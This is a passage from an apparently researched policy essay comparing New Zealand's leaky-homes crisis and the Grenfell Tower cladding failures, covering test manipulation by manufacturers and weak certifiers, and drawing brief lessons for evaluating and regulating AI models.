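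Builders did not always install the cladding that the council had approved. Bates, in *Council liable due to failure to issue an NTR*, describes a house from 2002–03 whose original plans specified solid plaster. The council approved a change to Insulclad, but the house was clad in Styroplast instead, so even a perfect assessment of Insulclad would not have covered the cladding that was used. Work began in May 2002, and nobody called the council to the site until 18 October.

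### One wall, two verdicts

When an owner and a council disagreed about compliance, either could ask for an official ruling, called a determination. The official making the ruling would ask whether an acceptable solution covered the cladding and whether the Authority had accredited the cladding. If neither was true, the wall was an alternative solution and needed its own evidence of compliance. Mumford used such rulings as evidence in his longer study, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

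The Department of Building and Housing's *Determination 2005/72* (2005) concerned a house where work ran from September 1998 to May 2004. The council had issued a consent for the cladding, but in October 2004 it explained why it now doubted that the finished wall complied.

The council had introduced extra inspections after an adjudication, but its inspectors had not carried them out on this house, so it had less evidence of how well the builders had done the work. The wall also had no cavity, so water that got past the surface could not easily escape. Without either safeguard, the council did not believe it could be satisfied on reasonable grounds that the wall would meet the functional requirement.

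This is a good argument, but the council could have raised much of it before construction started. The drawings should have shown that there was no cavity, and the council knew its own inspection routine. The functional requirement had not become stricter in the meantime, but the council had changed what evidence it demanded before it would call its grounds reasonable. By then homeowners were suing councils over leaks, so this council may have been protecting itself as well as applying what it had learned.

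In a case that reached the Building Industry Authority in April 2004, a council went further and stated that monolithic cladding without a 20 mm cavity, ventilation and drainage would cause irrecoverable damage to the structure if it leaked. It demanded proper ventilation or a different cladding. In effect, the council had replaced the performance standard with its own prescriptive rule.

### Why the inquiries kept the performance-based approach

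Hunn and colleagues did not find enough evidence that the new code's performance-based philosophy was "the culprit". They acknowledged that it was tempting to blame the code, since the vulnerable style of house had spread rapidly at about the same time, and they accepted that the less prescriptive approach had made this spread possible. They also reported almost universal support in the industry for the flexibility that approach allowed.

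The industry's support is weak evidence, because builders and manufacturers gained from the flexibility. A better argument is that many firms built sound houses under the same code. Hunn and colleagues noted that large housing companies using tried and tested designs generally avoided these leaks. The problems were concentrated in one-off houses and blocks of flats with complicated shapes and new materials, built under strong pressure to cut costs.

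They were also rather lenient towards councils, treating much of the criticism of inspectors as a case of "shoot the gate-keeper", and did not consider poor checking a fundamental cause. But Mumford says the councils' judgment in approving these designs "was wrong". The two views are compatible if the councils made bad decisions mainly because they had bad evidence.

In the last part of their report, Hunn and colleagues criticised the government's light-handed approach more directly. In the passages Laxon quotes, they wrote that the Authority had too little power and "needs teeth". The planners of the 1991 reform had also intended a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses, which they considered integral to the system. The government never introduced it, so New Zealand tried only part of the planned reform.

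A parliamentary committee reached similar conclusions in 2003. According to May, it blamed what it called a systemic failure on changes under the Building Act and too much reliance on market competition. The committee thought that many participants had not complied with the system and that some of the controls were badly designed. The NZ Herald reported that the committee made 63 recommendations, including an urgent revamp of the Act.

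Both inquiries endorsed performance-based regulation, but Hunn and colleagues also wanted more prescriptive acceptable solutions beneath the functional requirement, to give officials much more detail about how to meet it. They supported excluding face-sealed claddings, which rely on the outer surface to keep all the water out, from the approved list in high-risk areas until research had shown what worked.

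### The size of the damage

In 2002 nobody knew how many houses leaked. One of the few sources of data was a private surveying company, which had inspected 287 homes for prospective buyers and found that about 60% let in unacceptable amounts of water. Critics called the sample unrepresentative, and it included houses built before the 1920s as well as new ones.

Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated that repairs to flats would cost between $120 million and $240 million over ten years. They assumed that 1,200 to 2,400 new flats a year had monolithic cladding, that half would need repairs, and that each repair would cost $20,000. Some people told them that even this estimate might be too high.

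In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) produced a much larger estimate for the government, which Layton reports. PwC estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 of the dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 had weathertightness failures, with a consensus figure of 42,000. Repairing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, including legal and other transaction costs. That is about NZ$269,000 per dwelling, more than 13 times the repair cost that Hunn and colleagues had assumed.

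### Did any leaky house comply with the code?

Some defenders of the code argue that it cannot have caused the failure because builders were breaking it. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today claims, "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code", and adds that no version of the code before 2004 contained a face-sealed wall cladding. The writer regards the performance statements as the real code, and the acceptable solutions as simple recipes for simple buildings. Mumford agrees that leak-damaged buildings did not comply.

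Any wall that let in water that could damage the building had breached the code almost by definition, because the code required walls to keep such water out. But the breach usually became clear only after the damage. If the code had required a 20 mm cavity, an inspector with a ruler could have found the fault before the builder covered the cavity.

The argument therefore shows that the code was strict enough, but the code could still have been hard to enforce. A law that forbids AI developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe could also be hard to enforce. After a catastrophe, many people would agree that the developer had broken the law, but the regulator needs to know before the release whether it would break the law.

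### Would the old rules have prevented it?

May thinks the leaks would still have arisen under New Zealand's old prescriptive rules, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. In his view, particular faults in the new regime let the problem worsen.

North American experience strongly supports the first part. Buildings also leaked there, under rules that May describes as more prescriptive than New Zealand's. Around Vancouver, in Canada, developers built about 800 blocks of three or four storeys between 1980 and 1995, and more than half leaked. Hunn and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 affected flats, with repairs costing C$35,000 to C$40,000 on flats worth about C$150,000. In the United States, leaks behind synthetic stucco led to class actions against manufacturers.

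Vancouver is less helpful for the second part. The city tried and failed to solve the problem with revised guidelines in 1993, then stopped most use of one common type of synthetic stucco in January 1996. By then developers had been putting up leaky blocks for up to 15 years. New Zealand's new code had been in force for nine years when the Authority appointed Hunn and colleagues. These dates make it hard to say that prescriptive rules led to faster detection.

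However, New Zealand's officials could have acted on earlier American examples while the Mediterranean style was still spreading. North Carolina changed its rules in March 1996, and from 1997 required an internal drainage system behind synthetic stucco. Georgia adopted similar legislation the same year. In New Zealand, the industry did not form a working group on leaks until April 2001, and the Authority did not tell its minister until 30 April 2002. Its chairman later apologised for the delay, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

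The old standards committees might have picked up the foreign evidence sooner, and their slow pace might have kept most builders from using the new walls in the meantime. The form of the rule most plausibly made the crisis worse by allowing an untested combination of materials to spread to thousands of houses before anyone knew how it performed.

Detection was also delayed because owners worried about the value of their houses, builders worried about being sued, and many settlements were confidential. Zuccollo and Hensen add that a builder who found a leak would probably have attributed it to a faulty part rather than to the whole design. Zuccollo and colleagues also blame the decentralised system, in which individual councils made decisions with little feedback about how buildings performed. The AI incident reporting that California and New York require should reduce this problem, although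 a pattern of minor failures could still go unnoticed.

A more cautious government could have limited the number of houses at first. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss letting builders put up 1,000 houses to a new design and reviewing them regularly before allowing more. They doubt this would work for housing, because failures can take a long time to appear. But some of the frames Hunn and colleagues saw had rotted within two years, so even a fairly short trial might have given a warning.

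Prescriptive rules can also fail when the assumptions behind them are wrong. The Christchurch earthquakes showed that houses that complied with prescriptive codes were still at risk because ground conditions had been poorly understood. New Zealand's leaks also continued after the government tightened the rules in the mid-2000s. BRANZ's *Industry perceptions* (2020) cites several studies that, long after the change, found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old.

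### Was the reform worth it anyway?

Layton accepts that the leaks were a regulatory failure, but argues that the 1991 reform may still have done more good than harm. PwC estimated only the cost of repairs, so Layton makes a series of adjustments to that figure to estimate the net cost of changing the rules.

| Adjustment | Cost in NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
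| Convert to 1991 prices, since residential building prices rose 102% by 2008 | 5.6 |
| Spread repairs evenly over 1993–2020 and discount them to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Remove 23% for leaks that would have happened under the old rules | 1.46 |
| Remove sales tax of 12.5%, which the government receives and can spend | 1.30 |
| Add 10% for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

Discounting gives less weight to later costs. At 8% a year, $100 of repairs in 2020 counts as $9.94 in 1991. The 23% comes from May's view that leaks would have begun under the old rules but ended sooner. Layton assumes that officials would have taken three years to notice the problem, and three years is 23% of the 13 years from 1993 to 2005.

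Over those 13 years, builders put up $77.44 billion of buildings in 1991 prices. The $1.43 billion cost is about 1.8% of this, so Layton concludes that the reform could have paid for itself if greater innovation raised productivity by slightly more than 1.8% on average. Zuccollo and Hensen restate this as 1.8% "per annum", which could be read as growth of 1.8% every year. That would leave productivity 26% higher after 13 years, whereas Layton's calculation requires only an average saving of about $1.80 on every $100 of building.

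But Layton's comparison is flawed because he discounts the cost of the leaks to 1991 without discounting the $77.44 billion of building that produced the savings. If construction was spread evenly over the period, its discounted value was about $40 billion, and the saving needed to break even rises to 3.5%. The next table makes this correction, then varies his other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost in NZ$ billion | Saving needed to break even |
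|---|---|---|
| Layton's calculation | 1.43 | 1.8% |
| Discount the value of construction as well | 1.43 | 3.5% |
| Corrected, with a discount rate of 4% | 2.3 | 4.2% |
| Corrected, with no leaks under the old rules | 1.9 | 4.6% |
| Corrected, with ten years to notice leaks under the old rules | 0.4 | 1.1% |
| Corrected, with all repairs between 2002 and 2020 | 0.9 | 2.3% |

The New Zealand Treasury recommended the 8% discount rate at the time, but a high rate makes any policy look better if its damage appears decades later. However, Layton assumes that repairs began in 1993, when few owners could have known of a problem. This assumption makes the reform look worse, because later repairs would cost less in 1991 terms.

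The three-year lag is little more than a guess. Layton dates the Mediterranean style from the mid-1990s and the frequent use of untreated framing from 1995, so the first three years probably caused less than 23% of the damage, which would mean he deducts too much. Vancouver's experience suggests he deducts too little, since a prescriptive regime there took more than a decade to deal with its leaks.

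Layton mentions the effects of mould, stress and financial strain on people's health, but leaves them out because they are hard to measure. Including them would raise the corrected break-even saving by about a quarter of a percentage point for every $100 million of harm, in the same 1991 terms. The number of leaky homes is a larger source of uncertainty. If costs rose and fell in proportion to PwC's range of 22,000 to 89,000 dwellings, the corrected figure could be between 1.9% and 7.5%.

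Layton does not measure how much the reform improved productivity. Some of the apparent savings came from the faults, since a wall without a cavity is cheaper to build. Counting these savings as innovation would credit the reform with the shortcuts that led to the repair bills. His calculation shows only that the reform might have been worthwhile overall.

It also compares only the old regime with the new one. New Zealand could have adopted the performance-based code and still required a drainage cavity behind monolithic cladding wherever the risk of leaks was high. Builders told Hunn and colleagues that better flashings and a second line of defence against water would have added little to the cost of a new house. Layton agrees that the country would have been much better off if it had got the innovation without the leaks. A few specific rules about walls might have achieved much of that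 while leaving the rest of the building under performance-based rules.

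## Grenfell Tower: how the walls came to be accepted as compliant

Unlike New Zealand's moisture clause, England's broad functional requirement for walls was supported by detailed official guidance, but this did not prevent the disaster at Grenfell Tower. Between 2012 and 2016, a refurbishment covered the concrete building with combustible foam and plastic-cored panels, and the council's building control department let the work go ahead. In its first phase, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the finished walls did not meet requirement B4(1), which demands that walls adequately resist the spread of fire. In its second phase, it examined how so many professionals had come to accept them.

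### The routes to compliance

Approved Document B, the government's fire safety guidance, gave designers two ways to satisfy B4(1). One of them, sometimes called the linear route in the industry, dealt with the wall part by part in paragraphs 12.6 to 12.9. The table compares the route's main conditions with what the Inquiry found at Grenfell.

| Part of the wall | What the guidance asked for on a tall building | What Grenfell had |
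|---|---|---|
| Outer surface | Above 18 metres, a British rating of Class 0 or a European rating of at least B-s3, d2 | Panels with a European rating of E in the form used, and no British test of that product |
| Insulation | Material of limited combustibility, which hardly burns in a furnace at 750°C | Combustible plastic foam |
| Cavity barriers, which block fire inside the wall | Barriers at each floor, between flats, at the top of the wall and around windows | An incomplete design that did not follow the guidance |

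Paragraph 12.7 required insulation and "filler material" to be of limited combustibility, and some people argued after the fire that a panel's plastic core was a filler. The Inquiry disagreed. It thought the word naturally meant material for plugging gaps, and it had seen no evidence that anyone in the industry called a panel's core "filler" before the fire. On that reading, the guidance set conditions for the panel's surface and the insulation behind it, but none specifically for the three millimetres of polyethylene inside the panel.

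The other way was to burn a full-scale section of the wall in the British Standard test BS 8414. The laboratory builds a wall at least eight metres high, with a narrower wall at right angles to it, and lights a stack of timber in an opening at the bottom. The fire burns for 30 minutes and peaks at about three megawatts, to imitate flames coming out of the window of a burning room. The pass mark comes from BR 135, a guide from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that ran these tests. A wall fails if, within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower sensors, any sensor five metres above the opening stays more than 600°C above its starting temperature for at least 30 seconds.

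This test covers panels, insulation and barriers together, so it can reveal dangers that checks on single parts miss. But the 15-minute limit has no clear connection to how long residents may have to remain in their flats. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), a wall could pass the test and still let fire spread too quickly for a stay put policy. Nobody appears to have considered this possibility before the fire.

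The guidance was not binding, so a designer could also argue in some other way that a wall complied, as a New Zealand applicant can with an alternative solution. In June 2014 the Building Control Alliance, an industry group for the people who approve building work, suggested a desktop study, in which an accredited laboratory would use its existing test results to judge whether an untested wall would meet BR 135. A year later, the group also accepted studies by a "suitably qualified fire specialist", without saying which qualifications it meant. It added another option, a fire engineering assessment that would consider the building's shape, the risk of ignition and anything that would restrict the fire. Nobody used a desktop study or a fire engineering assessment for Grenfell.

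### An argument nobody made

Most witnesses who had worked on the design told the Inquiry that they thought the project had followed the linear route, or that they did not know which route it had followed. The wall could not have complied by the linear route, because the insulation was combustible. The full-scale route would have required a successful test of the tower's combination of panels, insulation and barriers. The council's surveyor never considered whether the tower's wall matched the one the insulation's manufacturer had tested.

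Exova, a fire engineering firm, was responsible for preparing a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower. It never finished its draft, which did not analyse the external wall or its compliance with B4(1). The main contractor, Rydon, then decided not to keep Exova on and did not realise that the strategy was incomplete. Rydon relied on its cladding subcontractor, Harley, to point out errors in the design. Harley thought that others, and ultimately the council, would make sure the design was safe. The architects, Studio E, did not understand that they were responsible for checking Harley's work.

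The Grenfell project had documents about individual products, but nobody had explained why those products, in that arrangement, made a safe wall for people who would stay indoors during a fire. A careful reader could have rejected the Nimrod aircraft's poor safety case, but Grenfell had no such argument to reject. The project's specification referred to a 2008 industry standard, which required fire performance to be demonstrated for a composite panel as a whole and the finished wall to follow the test evidence. Anyone who had looked up the standard should have noticed that this evidence was missing.

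English law already came close to requiring a written argument that the work would comply. Anyone proposing this kind of work had to deposit plans demonstrating that it would meet the regulations, and the council normally had five weeks to pass or reject them. Supporters of safety cases could reasonably say that a duty to write down the argument would have exposed the gap, but such a duty achieves little if nobody notices when the argument is missing.

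### What Class 0 measured

Most products that earned a Class 0 rating did so through two laboratory tests. In one, a sample 225 millimetres square faces a small furnace for 20 minutes, and the laboratory compares the heat it gives off with the heat from a non-combustible board. In the other, a longer sample stands at right angles to a hot panel, and the laboratory records how far flames travel sideways in ten minutes. A material of limited combustibility could earn the rating without these tests.

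Both tests were mainly for the linings of walls and ceilings inside a room, in the early stages of a fire. Approved Document B introduced Class 0 as the highest rating for "lining materials". A former official told the Inquiry that he could not explain why anyone had thought Class 0 appropriate for the outside of a building.

The furnace test is particularly poor at detecting a combustible core. The apparatus covers the sample's edges, and the aluminium face shields the plastic behind it. The plastic may melt and flow away without catching fire, so the laboratory records little heat. On a tower, the same panel has joints and a cavity behind it, and may have a large fire below.

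Earlier definitions of Class 0 were stricter or clearer. When the rating first entered the national regulations in 1965, a product with a combustible base could qualify only if at least an eighth of an inch (about 3.2 millimetres) of non-combustible material covered its exposed face. The aluminium on Grenfell's panels was half a millimetre thick. From 1972, a laboratory had to test a bonded surface together with the material behind it. The first Approved Document B, in 1985, left out this instruction and allowed the rating if the "surface of a composite product" met the conditions, so a reader could conclude that a sheet of plastic qualified if its facing did not burn.

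The warnings also weakened. The 1992 edition cautioned that combustible materials in cladding might be dangerous on a tall building even if the surface met the guidance. The 2006 edition kept a general warning about combustible materials but dropped the caution that a compliant surface might not make them safe.

### How guidance became the rule

In 1985 England replaced 306 pages of building regulations with 25. The technical detail moved into the Approved Documents, and officials at first changed its form more than its content. The Inquiry thinks the legal benefit of following an Approved Document encouraged people to concentrate on the guidance and forget the functional requirement. Some may have done so cynically, but the Inquiry suspects that many more, including council officers, felt more comfortable with prescriptive rules.

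According to the Inquiry, many construction professionals could not turn the broad language of the functional requirements into decisions about materials, and wanted someone to tell them what to do. Many people believed that a panel with a Class 0 surface was safe on any building. People also wrongly assumed that a wall that met BR 135 would always satisfy B4(1).

The flexible system made it less urgent to update the tests. If a product failed a test in the guidance, its manufacturer could look for another way to show compliance, so an outdated test no longer kept the product off the market. Manufacturers therefore had less reason to complain about bad tests, and no reason to complain about tests that were too easy to pass.

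Better advice was available from the industry. In 2011 the Centre for Windows and Cladding Technology, a trade body, told designers that mineral wool was the only commonly used insulation of limited combustibility. In March 2016 the cladding company Booth Muirie published a guide in which it identified Grenfell's type of panel and both of its foams as combustible. In April 2017, two months before the fire, the trade body warned that strictly following Approved Document B did not guarantee that a façade would perform adequately. The 2016 guide and the 2017 warning came too late for Grenfell's design, but a designer who knew the 2011 advice could have rejected the foam without any fire engineering.

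The EU's Code of Practice for AI is legally similar to an Approved Document, so developers may come to treat it as the law, as English builders did with their guidance. A test that the Code's users accept as good practice could then stay in use long after researchers have found better ones.

### Celotex RS5000: a test with hidden boards

Most of the insulation at Grenfell was Celotex RS5000, a rigid plastic foam. It was combustible, so it could not satisfy the linear route on a tall building. Celotex therefore wanted a full-scale test result to help it compete with Kingspan, whose K15 foam dominated the market for insulation on tall buildings.

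Celotex passed the fire test on its second attempt, in May 2014. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials, expert report says* reports that the test wall included six-millimetre magnesium oxide boards, which resist fire. The Inquiry found that Celotex had put two sets of these boards in critical positions to make sure the wall passed.

BRE's test report did not mention the boards, so a wall built from its description would have differed from the one that passed. The Inquiry found BRE complicit, although Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* shows that lawyers spent much of one hearing on whether the BRE employee who wrote the report knew about the boards.

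Celotex then advertised RS5000 as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height". This claim would have been misleading even if the test report had been honest, because BS 8414 tests a whole wall and the result does not apply to other walls that use the same foam. Celotex put this limitation in the small print. It also presented RS5000 to Harley as suitable for Grenfell, knowing that it was not, and Harley accepted it without asking in any detail whether it was safe. Inside Housing reported that, after the fire, Celotex withdrew the test and admitted that the wall it tested had differed from its description.

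### Kingspan K15: an old test for a new product

Kingspan's K15, a phenolic foam board with foil on both faces, made up only about 5% of the insulation at Grenfell, and Kingspan learned it had been used there only after the fire. Its history matters because K15 created the market that Celotex was trying to enter, and because Kingspan's internal records show in detail how the evidence for K15 stopped matching the product.

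In May 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a BS 8414 test. The wall had a masonry backing, and the Inquiry considers its components unrepresentative of a typical external wall. By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a version of K15 with different chemistry and small holes in the foil. The foil's manufacturer had warned in July 2005 that the holes could let gases from the burning foam escape and ignite. Kingspan sold the new version under the same name and continued to cite the 2005 result.

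In December 2007 a steel-framed wall with the new foam failed a fire test badly. Ivor Meredith, a project leader at Kingspan, called it a "raging inferno" in an internal report, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. The fire broke through the top barrier after 17 minutes, and the laboratory ended the test early because the building was in danger of catching fire. Meredith wrote that the new foam burned "on its own steam" and behaved very differently from the old one. Three more walls with the new foam failed between April and June 2008.

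Two of Meredith's superiors later defended Kingspan's failure to act by pointing out that BS 8414 tests a whole system, so another component might have caused the test failures. They were right about the test, but a pass also applies to the whole system, and Kingspan had spent years telling customers that the K15 foam itself had passed in 2005.

Kingspan's claim to Class 0 had a similar weakness. The company attached the foil to a board that did not burn, tested that combination, and applied the result to the foam product. It defended this by citing the guidance's wording on the surface of a composite product. One of its employees called the practice "a bit of a cheat". Internal documents from 2006 to early 2009 record repeated failed attempts to get the rating for the new foam.

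Certificates then made these claims look independently verified. In October 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that certifies building products, issued a certificate for K15. Kingspan supplied the sentence stating that K15 met the BR 135 criteria, and the BBA used it word for word. Kingspan had not told the BBA that the 2005 test involved an older foam or that four later tests had failed. The certificate also advised anyone planning a building over 18 metres to consult the manufacturer, which almost always recommended K15.

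In May 2009, Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a body formed by councils' building control departments, certified that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. Kingspan had given LABC no fire test data. Within days, Kingspan's technical manager ordered fire testing of K15 to stop, and he later confirmed that the company would rely on the certificate "until we are challenged".

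From 2006 Wintech, a façade consultancy, challenged the claim by asking how a test on masonry could support the use of K15 on steel-framed buildings. The objection was sound, and Wintech raised it without seeing Kingspan's failed tests, so an informed outsider could see that the published evidence did not support the claim. Kingspan's managers later acknowledged that the questions were valid, but at the time they resisted them and kept selling K15.

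### Arconic's panels: one result shared, one withheld

The panels on Grenfell were Reynobond 55 PE, which Arconic made in France. A specialist firm had cut and folded them into cassettes, which are shallow trays that hang on hidden rails. Panels of this type could also be riveted flat to a frame.

In December 2004 the French testing centre CSTB tested both forms of the panel, riveted and cassette, in a European test where the product lines a corner and a 30-kilowatt burner imitates a burning waste paper bin. The riveted panel achieved Class B. The cassette gave off more than 400 kilowatts of heat, and CSTB stopped the test after 850 seconds. The Inquiry points to features that could make cassettes more dangerous: cutting grooves for the folds exposes more of the core, their tray shape can trap molten plastic, and no rivets hold the aluminium skins in place.

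Arconic treated the cassette result as a fluke but did not repeat the test to check. Even the riveted result is doubtful, because in 2016 Claude Wehrle, a senior member of the company's technical sales team, wrote that Arconic had got its Class B by "arranging" the system to pass.

When Arconic applied to the BBA for a certificate, its contract required it to disclose any available test data. The BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel in May 2007, and Wehrle sent only the riveted result. The BBA knew that the panel could also be used in cassette form and could have asked about it. Its certificate of January 2008 covered both forms without distinguishing between them, and stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The only British fire tests the BBA had seen were for a different version with a fire-retardant core.

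By 2011 Arconic knew that the cassette was much more dangerous than the riveted panel. On 3 February 2014 Wehrle told the sales staff that every version with the ordinary plastic core was now Class E on the European scale, which runs from A1 (the best) to F. On 23 April the company's British sales representative, Deborah French, sent Harley the 2008 certificate without mentioning the change. Harley passed it on to Rydon and Studio E. The Inquiry thinks French believed that the new European class did not matter in Britain, because British rules required only Class 0.

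The BBA was reviewing the certificate at the time. By January 2015 it had written to Arconic at least 12 times to ask for any new information. Arconic did not provide any, but the BBA left the certificate in force.

Arconic told the Inquiry that designers were responsible for deciding whether a panel suited their building, and that the certificate claimed only that the panels could achieve Class B in some configurations. Studio E did have to make that decision, but it could not consider a result that Arconic had kept secret. Designers also read a certificate to learn how a product will perform in use, which is rarely the same as its best result. An Arconic executive accepted that the 2004 cassette result would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

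### What went wrong with the evidence

In all three cases, the tested item differed from the one on sale. Celotex's test wall had extra boards, Kingspan had changed its foam, and Arconic used a result for riveted panels to sell cassettes. An AI developer would create the same problem if it tested a model and then trained it further before release without showing that the extra training did not affect the result.

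Celotex and Kingspan also presented a test result for a whole wall as if it applied to one component. Similarly, suppose an AI developer tests a model together with a filter and a team that bans suspicious users, and finds that the combination stops nearly every attempt at misuse. If another company then offers the model with the filter but without the team, the test no longer shows that the model is safe.

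The third fault was that bad results stayed private. Between 2004 and June 2008, the tests described above on K15 and Reynobond produced two good results and five bad ones. The BBA's 2008 certificates drew on the two good ones. Both manufacturers had contractual duties to give the BBA relevant information, but such a duty is hard to enforce when only the manufacturer and its test partners know about a test. If laboratories had to register each test before it began, a regulator could ask about any missing results.

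A reader with no inside information could have found some of these faults by checking whether the specification of the tested wall matched the design for Grenfell. But even careful reading would not have revealed the missing cassette result. Safety cases need both someone to challenge the argument and a way to find evidence that the developer has left out.

### Rules, guidance or dishonesty?

The Inquiry called systematic dishonesty by manufacturers "one very significant reason" why the tower had combustible cladding. If Arconic had told Harley about the Class E rating, someone might have chosen the fire-retardant version that Arconic already sold. If Celotex and Kingspan had reported honestly, they would have had no valid basis for recommending their foams for general use on towers.

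However, a similar wall might have complied even if the manufacturers had been honest. In 1997 an earlier Arconic panel, Reynobond 160 PE, met the conditions for Class 0. Like Grenfell's panels, it had a three-millimetre polyethylene core between half-millimetre aluminium sheets, although the plastic and the coating were somewhat different. An honest manufacturer could plausibly have obtained the rating for a panel much like Grenfell's. A designer could then have put mineral wool behind it, added the right barriers and followed the linear route in full.

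Experiments at Edinburgh University suggest that such a wall could still have burned fiercely. They showed that the panels were by far the largest potential source of heat in Grenfell's wall. Even with mineral wool behind the panel, the fire spread to the whole panel. The experiments did not reproduce an entire tower, but they are strong evidence that a dangerous wall could have met the guidance without anyone lying.

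The panels, which were the main fuel, were accepted under a prescriptive rating with numerical limits, so it is difficult to blame the failure on a lack of prescription. Making Approved Document B binding would have turned a bad test into a legal requirement. A better prescriptive rule, such as the later Regulation 7(2), would have excluded the panels and both foams, and inspectors could have enforced it more easily than B4(1).

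The word "adequately" was not the main problem either. The government removed it from B4 in the regulations that took effect in 1992 and restored it in 1999. In between, the law simply required external walls to resist the spread of fire, yet the guidance still accepted Class 0 on tall buildings. The wall at Grenfell also did not meet the requirement, with or without the word.

But critics of performance-based rules have a good point about the foams. Neither could meet the linear route's condition for insulation. Their manufacturers got them onto tall buildings mainly by claiming success in the full-scale test, which existed to let designers use combustible materials if the whole wall performed well. Kingspan relied on its customers' poor understanding of that test. Without this flexible route, a buyer could have ruled out either product just by knowing it was a combustible foam.

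The functional requirement and the guidance also weakened each other. Designers could neglect the requirement because they had detailed guidance, and officials could tolerate flaws in the guidance because the requirement remained the law. In theory, each should have compensated for the other's flaws. But that would have required someone to ask whether a wall that followed the guidance would resist a fire, and nobody responsible for the wall at Grenfell did.

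## Who checks the argument, and who pays the checker

Several organisations were supposed to check the products on Grenfell Tower, the tests behind them or the design of the wall, and none of them stopped the work. Regulatory capture is one possible explanation. A checker can also pass a dangerous wall because it does not understand the evidence, has too few staff to read it, or answers to a government that does not want objections. These problems need different remedies. An official who can't interpret a fire test needs training, whoever pays them, but training won't help if the official already knows that the product is dangerous.

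Smith's *A disaster waiting to happen* quotes the Inquiry's chairman, Martin Moore-Bick, as saying that organisations contributed to the disaster "in most cases through incompetence but in some cases ...". He was speaking of manufacturers and builders as well as checkers. To tell which explanation fits each checker, we can ask what it knew and what it stood to lose by objecting.

### New Zealand's market for approval

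Under New Zealand's 1991 Act, councils had to accept the certificates of private certifiers. May explains that developers could exploit this system by building where the council was lenient, and then choosing between that council and a private certifier. Councils often avoided being strict because they wanted to encourage development. May calls the result a "race to the bottom" in approval standards, especially for unusual designs.

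The Act let the owner choose the certifier, but when a house was built for sale, the owner at that stage was the developer, not the family who would live with the leaks.

Incompetence explains at least as much as competition does. Neither the certifiers nor the councils could judge the new claddings. Later findings suggested that the certifiers were poorly trained and that the Building Industry Authority, which approved them, had not vetted them adequately. Measuring the harm done by competition would require comparing leaks in houses passed by certifiers with leaks in houses passed by councils. May doesn't make that comparison, and councils certainly also approved many leaky houses.

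The Authority's own funding looks less troubling. Its income came from fees that developers paid when they applied for building approval, so it probably depended on how much was built. But a developer could not punish the Authority by switching to a rival, as it could with a certifier.

Certifiers also had to carry insurance, which might have given insurers a reason to reward careful certifiers. But the insurers withdrew only once the leaks had become a crisis, when the houses were already rotting. Their withdrawal put many certifiers out of work, including the second-largest firm in Auckland.

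### The laboratory

The British government privatised the Building Research Establishment (BRE) in 1997. BRE continued to advise the government on fire safety and to draft amendments to Approved Document B. For many years it was also the only organisation in the country able to run the full-scale fire test for walls, and manufacturers paid it to test their products.

Some of what followed fits the definition of capture well. After the disastrous test of Kingspan's K15 foam in December 2007, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had been fully involved in the fire and had kept burning after the flame source was out. Kingspan did not want this in the report, and BRE agreed to write only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria. In 2014, after Celotex's wall failed a test, the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company on how to improve it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry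 also saw a recording of him advising a Kingspan employee, during a test, on how to argue about the results.

Familiarity and poor management seem to explain this better than fear of losing customers to a laxer laboratory, since for years there was no other British laboratory to go to. The manager had received no training in independence, and his superiors had never discussed with him what advice he must not give. BRE did not properly check that the materials in a test wall matched the drawings, which sometimes arrived only after the test. But training the manager would not have been enough, because a senior BRE scientist had already advised Kingspan in 2004 on how best to meet the criteria.

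BRE also served the public poorly when the government was the customer. In 2001, under a government contract, it tested a wall with the type of plastic-cored panel later used at Grenfell. The results were striking, but BRE did not clearly explain the danger, and the department responsible neither published the results nor warned the industry. After privatisation, officials had told BRE to provide the services in its contracts and not to volunteer policy advice. Public funding therefore does not guarantee a frank answer if the contract does not allow for one.

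### The certifiers

Manufacturers paid the British Board of Agrément (BBA) for certificates that designers and inspectors relied on. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry considers this conflict of interest the root of the BBA's failures. In November 2007, for example, the BBA negotiated with Arconic, the manufacturer of Grenfell's type of panel, over the wording of the panel's certificate. It also let Arconic ignore the BBA's later requests for information.

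However, the BBA was also incompetent. For some years nobody there had real expertise in how materials behave in fire, and until 2016 it consulted outside experts only haphazardly. In July 2013 it certified that K15 met the official guidance on insulation for tall buildings, although it should have known that a phenolic foam could not. If a neutral fund had paid for the certificate, the BBA would have had less reason to please Kingspan, but its staff would still have known too little about fire.

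Ignorance was a larger part of the problem at Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the councils' joint body. Its certificates were meant to help products get through building control easily and quickly. The people who drafted those for K15 and Celotex's RS5000 did not understand the full-scale test or know the difference between a Class 0 surface and a material of limited combustibility. Their ignorance explains the original mistakes, but not why LABC failed to correct them after several outsiders had warned it about K15. The Inquiry concluded that LABC was willing to accommodate the manufacturers at the expense of people who relied on its certificates.

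### Who checked the certifiers

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses laboratories and certifiers, including BRE and the BBA. It is a non-profit company and the only national accreditation body, but it gets most of its money from the organisations it accredits.

UKAS's policy was to review each of the BBA's certification schemes at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it reviewed the scheme for walls and cladding only once, in 2009. It was also supposed to watch BRE carry out a full-scale fire test every four years, but in that period it watched only one, in 2016. It almost always announced its visits in advance, and it relied on the organisations to report their own serious mistakes. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious error in its K15 certificate and neither told UKAS nor recorded the error where UKAS would find it.

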